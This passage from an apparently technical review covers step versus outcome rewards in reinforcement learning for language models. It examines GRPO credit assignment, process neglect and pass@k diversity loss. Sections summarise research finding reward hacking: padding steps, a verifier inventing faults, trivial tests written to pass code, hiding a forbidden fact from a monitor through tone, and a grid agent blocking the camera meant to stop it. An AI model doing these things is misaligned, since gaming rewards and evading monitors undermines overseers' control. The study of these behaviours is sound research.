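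Adding the step scores directly to the advantage can make training reinforce below-average conversations once most conversations go fairly well. Suppose a conversation ends worse than the others in its group and has an advantage of −0.3, but its replies have an average step score of 0.03. With a coefficient of 15, the step scores add 0.45 on average. The total is then +0.15, so training reinforces the conversation.

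The remedy is to subtract the conversation's own average step score from each reply's score:

$$A_t=A^{\text{out}}+\alpha\,(r_t-\bar r)$$

Here $A^{\text{out}}$ is the advantage for the final result, $r_t$ is the score of reply $t$, $\bar r$ is the average score over the conversation, and $\alpha$ is the coefficient. In the example, a reply that scored 0.04 now gets −0.15 and one that scored 0.02 gets −0.45. The average stays at −0.3, so the step scores only redistribute credit among the replies. The model scored +22.4 with centring and +10.0 without it.

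Each step score still measures only the immediate effect of a reply. If the model firmly refuses a refund and the partner gets angry before calming down, the refusal gets less credit than the replies after it, even if the refusal made the good ending possible.

A small spread in the final scores can distort the balance in the other direction. If the results in a group have a standard deviation of 0.02, dividing by it gives an attempt 0.02 above average an advantage of 1, which far outweighs the step scores. *EIBench* therefore never divides by less than 0.1, which reduces that advantage to 0.2. Without this limit, the score fell from +22.4 to +14.4.

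When every step has its own reward, a step's position in the attempt can also affect how much credit it gets. In *Teaching an Agent to Sketch One Part at a Time*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draw and rewarded each part for how closely the drawing so far matched a reference. In the standard version of GRPO that they describe, a part's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from that part onward, so in a five-part sketch the first part's advantage combines five rewards and the last part's only one. If drawings generally look more like the reference as parts are added, an ordinary last part also gets positive credit just for coming last.

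Du and colleagues instead compared each part only with other attempts at the same part. This removes the advantage of coming last and gives every part equal weight in training, even parts where the attempts hardly differ.

### Is a middle weight best?

In all four sweeps, the best score came from a weight between the lowest and highest tested. This is weaker evidence for a middle weight than it looks. If the weight made no difference, the best score would still fall on a middle value three times out of five in a sweep of five values, and half the time in a sweep of four. It would do so in all four sweeps about one time in nine.

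The ALFWorld sweep is the only one in the table that includes both extremes, and both scored at least seven points below the equal mixture. But the researchers trained only one model at each weight and tested it three times on 128 tasks. These tests are noisy. Halfway through the study's main run, three tests of the same model gave 89.1%, 89.8% and 97.7%.

One of the study's checks suggests that results also vary between training runs. The study's main method gives more step-level credit to steps where the model's response was more surprising according to its own probabilities. It scored 96.88%. When the researchers randomly shuffled these weights within each attempt, the score fell to 88.54%. The shuffled weights still averaged about 0.75, yet a fixed weight of 0.75 had scored 92.41%. Random weights may themselves lower the score, but part of the four-point gap could be due to chance in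 training. The differences among the three middle weights are smaller than this gap.

The researchers also picked the best of about sixty saved versions of the model using the same tests they report, which inflates the scores. The effect seems small for the main method, since its final version scored 96.09%.

Jiang and Ferraro found the sharpest peak, at a weight of 0.3. On AIME25, this weight scored 11.6 points higher than its neighbours, but the test has only 30 problems, so the lead is about three and a half problems. The scores are averages over eight runs, which accounts for luck in training only if each run trained a new model. The same weight also scored highest on the other two benchmarks, so luck with a few problems is an unlikely explanation, but one unusually good training run could still have produced all three results.

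On tool use, training barely improved on the original model at a weight of 0.1, added 18 points at 0.3, and added less than half that at 0.5. A gradual trade-off between steps and results shouldn't produce such a narrow peak, so unstable training seems at least as likely an explanation. The sweep also used the same benchmarks as the main results, so those results may be partly due to a weight that happened to suit these benchmarks.

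The search experiments used 830 test questions, so the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.7 points. The scores of 33.6, 35.6 and 34.5 are therefore too close to rank. The improvement from 30.0 to 35.6 is less likely to be due to chance, but Tao and colleagues caution that their comparisons rest on single training runs. Outcome rewards alone produced four fifths of the improvement over the untrained model.

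*EIBench* has the largest gain from step scores, 27 points. It used the same 213 scenarios for both validation and testing, so the exact coefficient may suit those scenarios better than others. The trained model also did well with a simulated partner played by a different language model, scoring +16.6 where the original model scored −23.7, so the improvement is unlikely to be only a quirk of one simulator.

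The sweeps support rewarding some steps as well as the final result on long tasks, but they suggest that putting too much weight on the steps can do harm. They don't support any particular weight. A developer who copied a weight of 0.3 to another project would get a different effective weight if the step scores varied more or the tasks were harder.

How the researchers computed and assigned the step scores often mattered as much as the weight:

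| Study | Change | Score with the change | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Ferraro, AIME25 | Same judge, but no rubrics for skills | 51.7 | 63.3 |
| The ALFWorld study | Weights shuffled among the steps | 88.54 | 96.88 |
| *EIBench* | Step scores not centred | +10.0 | +22.4 |
| Tao and colleagues | Credit for progress many turns later | 28.9 | 35.6 |

### Better credit or a different goal

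Weighting the steps can raise scores by improving learning or by changing the goal. Knowing where the step scores come from helps to distinguish these two effects.

On ALFWorld, step-level credit comes from the results of the attempts, so all five mixtures have nearly the same goal and differ mostly in how the agent learns. The goals aren't identical because step-level credit discounts later success by 5% per step, which slightly favours finishing early. Mixing the two kinds of credit limits the errors of both. Episode-level credit can't separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt. Step-level credit can, but it sometimes compares agents that see the same thing after different histories, when one may already have done half the task.

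This kind of step-level credit only works if attempts often pass through the same situations. In a sample from the final ALFWorld model, 96% of steps had at least one match to compare with. The ALFWorld study took its step-level credit from another method, which Tao and colleagues tried on their search task. It scored 27.7 there, below the 30.0 for outcome rewards alone. Search agents probably see the same text less often, which would leave the method with few useful comparisons.

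The step scores in *EIBench* measure mood and trust, as does its final score, so a learning effect is the more likely explanation there too. The run without step scores stopped improving after about 80 of its 250 training updates, so a moderately longer run would probably not have closed the gap, though this doesn't rule out a change in goal.

In the search experiments, the goal shifts a little. Tao and colleagues base the credit for a tool call on how much of the remaining gap to the right answer it closes:

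$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the average negative log-probability per token of the right answer after $k$ tool calls, plus a small constant. A call that halves $d_k$ earns 0.69, and one that doubles it loses 0.69. As with potential-based rewards, the intermediate terms cancel when the credits are summed, so repeating a useless search earns nothing overall. But the potential isn't zero at the end, so an agent that finds the right evidence and then gives a wrong answer keeps its credit for the evidence.

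The training method also averages this credit over up to three tool calls and adds a share of the final result to the last three calls. Each unit of the coefficient adds 1.6 times the advantage for the final result to the last tool call. Raising the coefficient therefore strengthens the reward for the outcome as well as for the steps, which makes this sweep harder to interpret.

Step grades from a language model can change the goal much more. Suppose one way of solving problems is right 80% of the time and gets an average step grade of 0.5 out of 1, while another is right 40% of the time and gets 0.8. With a step weight of 0.3, the first method gets an average reward of 0.71 and the second gets 0.52. With a weight of 0.7, they get 0.59 and 0.68. The less accurate method gets the higher reward once the weight exceeds about 0.57.

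This could explain why Jiang and Ferraro's model did worse than the untrained one on all three benchmarks at a weight of 0.7. Slow learning would have left it near its starting level, so either it learned to earn good grades at the expense of right answers, or its training broke down. The mixed reward during training would help to show which happened, since it would have risen as accuracy fell in the first case and fallen along with accuracy in the second.

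Zhu and colleagues deliberately changed the goal. Their main test counts an answer only if every step is also correct, so a high step weight brings the reward closer to what they measure. At a step weight of 0.8, a model that gets 90% of answers right but always makes a flawed step earns 0.18 on average. A model that gets both the answer and every step right half the time earns 0.5. The second model earns more at any step weight above about 0.44, even though it gets far fewer final answers right.

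## Experiments on language models: what happens to the quality of the steps

When only the final result earns a reward, a model gains from careful steps only if they make the right result more likely. Whether this training leads a model to neglect the steps therefore depends largely on how often careless work gets the right result anyway. In experiments, the steps were better after such training in some cases and worse in others.

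### Lucky answers become rarer

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reaches a right answer through worthless reasoning. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit, and the model must give the fewest weighings on a balance that will find it. The model first weighs the two lightest coins against the two heaviest. These wouldn't balance even if all four coins were genuine, so its conclusions from the weighing are unfounded. It then answers 2, which is correct and would earn the full outcome reward.

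Before training, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues had Claude, another language model, check the reasoning, and it found flaws behind 26% of the correct answers. After GRPO training on final answers alone, the figure was 8%. The two figures may come from different sets of questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but process neglect would have led to a rise.

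A short formula shows why this can happen. Suppose valid reasoning always gives the right answer, and flawed reasoning does so with probability $\varepsilon$. If a share $\alpha$ of attempts has valid reasoning, the average reward is

$$\alpha+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha$$

Ye and colleagues use this formula to show that outcome rewards also reinforce lucky answers. But the formula means that, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the model gets more reward by reasoning validly more often.

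The base model got an average of 23.4% of answers right across five maths tests. If 26% of those right answers were lucky, flawed reasoning led to a right answer about 7% of the time. Outcome-only training raised the average to 49.9%. With $\varepsilon$ still at 7%, the formula puts the lucky share of right answers at 8%, the same as the measured figure. Given the doubt about the questions, such a close match is partly chance, but it suggests that training could have reduced the lucky share just by making valid reasoning more common, even if flawed reasoning was still as likely to give a right answer.

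This benefit disappears as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1. If a flawed method always gives the right answer, valid reasoning earns nothing extra.

Ye and colleagues also tested a filter called PROF, which keeps the outcome reward but uses step grades to choose which attempts the model trains on. The model makes more attempts than it needs, and a separate model grades their steps. PROF then keeps the correct answers with the best grades, along with a similar number of wrong ones if possible. The share of correct answers with flawed steps fell to 6%, and the better of two versions raised average accuracy to 51.7%.

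These gains are small, and the filter is only moderately selective. Among the base model's correct answers, discarding the worst-graded half removed 66% of those with flaws, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

### Judges that learn to find the faulty step

Outcome-only training can also teach a model to check steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to judge other models' solutions. The judge writes out its thoughts, labels each step as valid or not, and decides whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if its verdict on the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of what it wrote about the steps.

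If accurate checking makes the verdict right more often, GRPO reinforces the checking along with the verdict, because it credits the whole response equally.

Fan and colleagues measured this with ProcessBench, a test in which a judge has to find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there is none. After training on 3,200 solutions, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters improved from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100. A version that reasons at greater length improved from 60.3 to 85.2. The first model gained only 0.7 points when it had to give its labels without writing out its thoughts.

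The gains were smaller when the judges assessed agents that use tools. Before training, three judges found the first error in 42% to 44% of cases. Training raised those rates by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Fan and colleagues suggest that an agent often fails because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively. In such cases, no single step may be clearly wrong.

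They also derive a lower bound on how much the judge's thoughts reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;\mathbf{Y}\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid \mathbf{Y},R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the thoughts $Z$ carry about the correctness of the steps $\mathbf{Y}$, beyond what the judge's internal representation $R$ contained before it started reasoning. The first term on the right is the initial uncertainty about $D$, which is whether the solution is right. The second term depends on the judge's error rate $P_e$, and the third is the uncertainty about $D$ that would remain if the correctness of every step were known.

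Suppose the verdict has two equally likely outcomes, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the trained judge errs 10% of the time, which makes the second term 0.47. If the steps fully determine the verdict, the thoughts must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the verdict remain once the steps are known, as might happen in an agent's task, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

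Even a positive bound doesn't guarantee that the judge can locate an error, because detecting that some step is wrong already counts as information about the steps and is enough for the verdict. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seems to have relied on detecting errors without locating them. Its verdicts improved quickly, but its ability to find the faulty step peaked early in training and then declined.

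These experiments trained models to judge solutions, not the agents that produce them. A model that can spot a faulty step in someone else's solution may still take such steps itself if it usually gets the reward anyway.

### Longer answers and incoherent reasoning

Outcome-only training looks worse on other measures of step quality. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and had language models sort the steps of its answers into useful steps and four less valuable kinds, such as redundant steps and errors.

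| Rewards in training | Average accuracy | Useful steps | Position of first error (0 = start, 1 = end) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.5% | 54.8% | 0.665 | 5,727 |
| Final answer only | 55.8% | 56.8% | 0.606 | 6,936 |
| Final answer and sub-questions | 65.9% | 60.7% | 0.638 | 6,948 |
| The same, then step quality | 66.4% | 64.5% | 0.703 | 5,815 |

Outcome-only training slightly raised the share of useful steps, but answers grew 21% longer, so the amount of low-value writing probably grew too. The first error also came earlier, which isn't necessarily worse, since a model may correct it later.

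The last row shows the results of adding a second stage of training, in which wrong answers get no reward. Right answers get a larger reward if a larger share of their steps is useful, and a slightly smaller one if they have many steps. This stage shortened the answers and improved both measures of quality, but most of the gain in accuracy came from the sub-questions.

Rewarding step quality only when the answer is right means a model gets no reward for neat steps that lead to a wrong answer. The model can still give up some accuracy for neater steps, as in the earlier calculation for logic puzzles, but no such loss appeared in this experiment.

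The quality measures favour the second stage because they use the same categories it rewarded. But three experts compared 200 pairs of correct answers, and 70.5% of the time they preferred the fully trained model's answer to the outcome-only model's.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared rewards for steps with rewards for answers in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school maths. A step earned credit if its result matched a calculation in the reference solution. The paper measured accuracy on 1,319 questions and the quality of the reasoning on 45 of them, split evenly among easy, medium and hard.

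| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Deviation from reference length | Steps that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 steps | 79% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps | 77% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps | 84% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps | 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, rewarding only the steps made the reasoning more valid and brought its length closer to the reference, but the results show the reverse. The model trained this way had the best accuracy and the worst reasoning. Its reasoning was probably poor because the reward checked each calculation separately, so a solution could contradict itself between correct calculations and still earn credit.

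The outcome-only model fits the description of process neglect, since its accuracy rose while its reasoning became less valid. But the fall from 56% to 40% is only seven questions, which could be chance. The fall to 22% is 15 questions, too many to explain by the small sample alone, although each reward had only one training run. The gains in accuracy over the untrained model are also hard to interpret, because that model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

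### When a right answer proves nothing

Some tasks, such as proofs, have no final answer to check. The question already states the conclusion, so only the steps can be right or wrong. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe that models rewarded for correct final answers still often write invalid proofs, and that they judge other invalid proofs to be valid even when the errors are obvious.

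Researchers trained a verifier to score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A second model then learned to write proofs and assess them honestly. In its reward, the verifier's score for the proof had a weight of 0.76 and the quality of the self-assessment 0.24. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof can earn 0.24 by accurately explaining what is wrong with it, but earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

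Using a lot of computation per problem, the resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. So rewarding the quality of proofs can work very well. But Shao and colleagues compared their model with other companies' models, not with a copy trained only on final answers, so their results don't measure how much outcome rewards lead a model to neglect the quality of its steps.

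Formal proofs avoid the problem because, in a language such as Lean, a program accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Rewarding an accepted proof therefore also rewards valid steps, and $\varepsilon$ is zero.

### The argument that outcome training favours shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, make a more general case against outcome rewards. They divide what a model can learn from a problem into the real reasoning, $C$, and a shortcut, $S$, such as a pattern in the wording that happens to go with the right answer. They assume that the shortcut alone predicts the reward $R$ during training, so that the real reasoning adds nothing:

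$$R \perp C \mid S$$

They also assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Under these assumptions, a model that uses only the shortcut can earn as much reward as one that reasons, and they conclude that training will favour the shortcut. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the shortcut works on that data too. Rewarding the steps does help, if we also assume that a shortcut cannot produce valid steps.

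The first assumption is very strong because it requires a shortcut that works about as often as real reasoning, with $\varepsilon$ close to 1. The rough estimate of $\varepsilon$ in the experiment by Ye and colleagues was 0.07. The assumption is more plausible for multiple-choice questions, narrow sets of similar problems, or code whose tests a hard-coded answer can pass.

The second assumption often seems reasonable, but Chen and colleagues measure difficulty by how many examples a model needs when it starts from random weights. Language models start reinforcement learning with a lot of reasoning ability, so real reasoning may take little extra training. Even if the shortcut is easier, the proof shows only that it exists and earns the full reward. It is a further assumption that training prefers the easier of two equally rewarded solutions, although much research on neural networks supports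 it.

If the grader misses some kinds of errors, a model can learn shortcuts that produce steps that only look valid. Chen and colleagues accept this, but argue that step rewards still help if the model's shortcuts produce errors that the grader catches.

The experiment used 472 maths problems in two versions, one with the usual rules and one with a changed rule. For example, if addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The results are averages over five runs.

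| Model | Outcome-trained, usual rules | Outcome-trained, changed rules | Step-trained, usual rules | Step-trained, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Models rewarded for their steps performed far better when the rules changed than models rewarded for results, though the two had nearly the same accuracy under the usual rules. The models rewarded for results often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated using the old one.

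These results don't show that outcome training caused the problem, because there are no scores for the untrained models, which may have relied on the old rules just as much. The "shortcut" in this test is also the normal order of operations, which is correct reasoning for normal problems. The experiment therefore measures how well a model overrides a habit when told to, rather than whether it has replaced reasoning with a trick. The judge that got better at verdicts but worse at finding errors is closer to what the theory describes.

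### Padding, repetition and invented faults

Models can exploit step rewards too. Besides testing their filter, Ye and colleagues tried the more common method of adding the average step grade to the outcome reward. The model raised its average by padding its answers with wordy, repetitive steps, and the answers grew longer without limit. Its accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for outcome rewards alone. The gap was larger for a model from the Llama family, which scored 15.7% with the combined reward and 23.6% with outcome rewards alone.

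Averaging the step grades can reward padding. For example, an answer with four good steps graded 0.9 and one doubtful step graded 0.3 averages 0.78. Adding ten steps that restate earlier results, each graded 0.95, raises the average to 0.89 without improving the doubtful step. Summing the grades would reward padding even more. Similar padding may have contributed to the poor results at high step weights in the earlier sweeps.

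In the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, the model rewarded only for steps also wrote long solutions and sometimes repeated steps. Repeating a correct step raises the share of correct steps, so a solution with three right steps and one wrong one goes from 75% to 86% correct if it repeats each right step once. The researchers penalized solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference, but the penalty evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

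A well-designed length penalty can work. When Liu and colleagues removed theirs, answers grew from 5,815 to 7,882 tokens and the share of useful steps fell by about two percentage points.

Graders can game their rewards too. Shao and colleagues at first rewarded their verifier for matching the scores mathematicians had given to proofs. For a flawed proof, it could earn the full reward by giving the right score and justifying it with faults that didn't exist. So they trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But the model that produced these ratings also helped set the reward, so some of the improvement could come from the verifier learning to write reports that this model rates highly, even if the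 faults aren't real.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) split the outcome reward in a coding task into partial credit for each test passed. This did little to prevent reward hacking, which took hold slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant.

### Judging each step by its prospects

A reward can also fail by encouraging a plan that spans several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a model that writes tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. The tests are rewarded if they are valid and correct, even if they cover very little of the task, and the code is rewarded for the share of those tests it passes.

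Suppose a model earns 1 for writing tests, whether thorough or trivial, and then earns the share of those tests that its code passes, which is 50% for thorough tests and 95% for trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, so it favours trivial tests by 1.95 to 1.5. The reward for the first step doesn't prevent this because it is the same for both kinds of test.

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It trains each step only on the reward for that step, so a later reward can't reinforce an earlier step that made it easier to earn. To keep the agent working toward distant goals, an overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be for the rest of the task. If $r_t$ is the immediate reward for step $t$ and $A_t$ is the overseer's approval, the two methods maximize

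$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t+A_t$$

This resembles potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, where an agent needs to look only one step ahead. But MONA uses the overseer's estimate of a step's value instead of its true value under the rewards. If the rewards contain a loophole, a step that prepares to exploit it has a high true value, but the overseer has no reason to approve it.

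In the coding experiment, both methods used the same rewards. Over ten runs each, models given ordinary training wrote trivial tests and earned high rewards, but their code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Models trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better code. In the example, trivial and thorough tests both earn 1 at the first step, so MONA gives the model no reason to prefer either kind, and the quality of its tests depends on what it would have done anyway. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which makes the task less realistic.

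In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without a certain fact about the applicant and then decide from the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of the fact. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hint at the fact through the tone of the rewritten text, which the monitor missed.

The third experiment, on a small grid, varied how far ahead the agent looked. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the job as intended, and agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large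 errors, some agents that looked an intermediate distance ahead performed well without blocking the camera.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens next. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing this approval with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The copy responded to the tone of the summary, so the agent again learned to convey the forbidden fact without the monitor detecting it. Many automatic step rewards, including those that estimate the chance of success from further attempts, also depend on results, so they can reproduce a loophole in the final reward.

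An agent trained with MONA won't learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that looks up the expected output for each test. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead. They saw MONA as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer judge reliably.

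## Experiments on language models: exploration, risk appetite and guessing

A right-or-wrong reward for the final answer does not encourage a model to learn more than one way of solving a problem. The model's average reward on a prompt is its total probability of giving a right answer, so always using one correct method brings the same average reward as switching among five correct methods. Even so, training tends to concentrate on one method.

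### How one right answer crowds out another

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time and by geometry 10%, and fails otherwise. Both methods always give the right answer, so they beat the average reward of 0.5 by the same amount. But the model tries algebra four times as often, so training reinforces algebra four times as much. After one basic training update with a step size of 1, the ratio of algebra to geometry rises from 4 to about 4.65. At first both methods become more common as failures decline, but once failures are rare, algebra also grows at the expense of geometry.

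Li and Li (2026), in *LAD*, show a similar effect in a task with 50 possible actions, where the good actions form three separate clusters. They trained a policy with GRPO and a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best policy under this combination covers all three clusters, but the trained policy settled on a single action. The learning process therefore caused the loss of variety.

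Researchers usually measure variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem is right, averaged over problems. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 97%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half scores 50% on both. The second model is better for a user who wants one answer, and the first is better for a user who can check ten, for example with a test suite.

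### The dispute over pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before training with right-or-wrong rewards (the base models) and after it. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but reduces the number of problems it can solve at all.

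One objection is that base models get many of their extra right answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, the trained model did better than its base model, especially on AIME 2025. But luck can't explain all the extra right answers. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one fully correct solution for 24 of them.

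Yang (2026) raises another, statistical objection in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Estimates for neighbouring values of $k$ come from the same attempts, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires clear evidence that the trained model is ahead at some $k$ and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with ordinary limits on answer length, only one passed, and it no longer passed after a correction for running several tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence.

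The limit on answer length matters because base models tend to write longer answers. With an 8,000-token limit, one base model ran out of space in 31% of its attempts and its trained version in 12%. Unfinished attempts count as wrong, which can hide a base model's lead at large $k$. Yang therefore repeated the comparison on 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit.

| Trained model | Lead over its base model at $k=1$ | Lead at $k=128$ | Does Yang's test support a crossing? |
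|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Yang also trained several copies of one small model and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at each hard problem. All four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096, they trailed by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, although only one of the four passed the strict test for having been overtaken. A copy that learned from written solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout. The average number of different answers per problem fell from 18.2 to about 4 with GRPO and to 8.6 with written solutions.

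So the loss appears in only some models, and it is small next to the gain at $k=1$. All the models tested are small by the standards of late 2026, and Yang didn't test agents that use tools over many turns.

### Which problems a model loses

Training can make one hard problem easier and another harder, even when the model initially solved both equally often. Yang describes two competition problems that the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never.

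DeepScaleR lost 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once in 128 attempts and gained about 12 others, a net loss of about 21, or 2.0 points. Some of these changes are luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 128. But on the lost problems, the trained models usually finished normally and kept giving the same wrong answer. Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to nine problems it persistently failed, and still only 17% of its attempts were right.

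Training can make a model lose solutions to problems it rarely solves, because those solutions seldom appear in training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses concentrated on problems where the base model is right so rarely that a small group of attempts is unlikely to include a success. If the model is right 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 92% chance of containing no right answer, while 256 attempts have a 92% chance of containing at least one. When no attempt in the group succeeds, the rewards don't reinforce the rare solution, so training on other problems can remove it.

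In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that most training updates can't raise pass@256. A problem solved in one of eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 12.5%, so its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem can only make the model more reliable and less varied. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, their model's average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

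During this training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Standard GRPO would learn nothing from groups of attempts that all fail, so the gain presumably came from making the wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for untried ones.

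### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder to solve. In Liu's model, a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies with the same probabilities on every problem, and each strategy is the only one that works on some problems. Raising the probability of one strategy then lowers another's, so the problems that only the other strategy can solve become harder.

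For example, suppose algebra solves 70% of problems, geometry solves the other 30%, and the model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If training makes the model use algebra 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66% and pass@10 falls to about 90%.

A model that recognizes which problems need geometry can avoid this trade-off, and language models do adapt their approach to the question. Liu also proves that the loss disappears if the model can learn a separate policy for each problem, or if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. Real models fall between using one mixture of strategies for all problems and learning a separate policy for each. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it doesn't rule out that training creates new ones.

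More informative rewards can help a model learn something it almost never does. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the exact words earned a reward, a model that started with a 3.5% chance of producing them made no progress for about 40 updates, then learned to produce them, but a model that started at 0.5% never did. Rewarding the second model for how closely its text matched the quotation raised its success rate to nearly 50%. This reward also came only once, at the end, so the improvement came from grading the result more finely, not from rewarding steps.

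Other methods change how training finds or rewards rare solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the model a little help from a teacher on problems near its limit, so that some attempts succeed and can be reinforced. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole set of answers by multiplying its average reward by the variety of its strategies, and reports pass@k gains of up to 20%.

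Rewarding variety can change which policy is best as well as how the model learns. If the score is accuracy multiplied by variety, and variety is the number of distinct strategies divided by the number of answers, four correct answers that all use one method score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Four answers that each use a different method, two of them correct, score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The less accurate set gets the higher score, which suits a user who can check several answers but not one who wants a single reliable answer.

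### Is GRPO a tournament?

GRPO compares a model's attempts with one another, but it scores them by their distance from the group's average, not by rank, so it doesn't encourage the same gambling as a prize for first place. If three attempts score 5, 6 and 20, their advantages are −0.78, −0.63 and +1.41. If the middle attempt scores 19 instead of 6, the advantages become −1.41, +0.63 and +0.78. A tournament would reward the middle attempt equally in both cases, because it comes second in both.

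With a right-or-wrong reward, if $m$ of $G$ attempts are right, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-m}{m}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{m}{G-m}}$$

In a group of ten, a single right answer gets +3, and nine right answers get +0.33 each. This resembles a shared prize, but an attempt can be right without beating the others. On any one prompt, the method with the higher chance of success gets the higher average advantage, regardless of other differences between the methods. Training therefore favours a gamble only if it is more likely than the alternative to produce a right answer.

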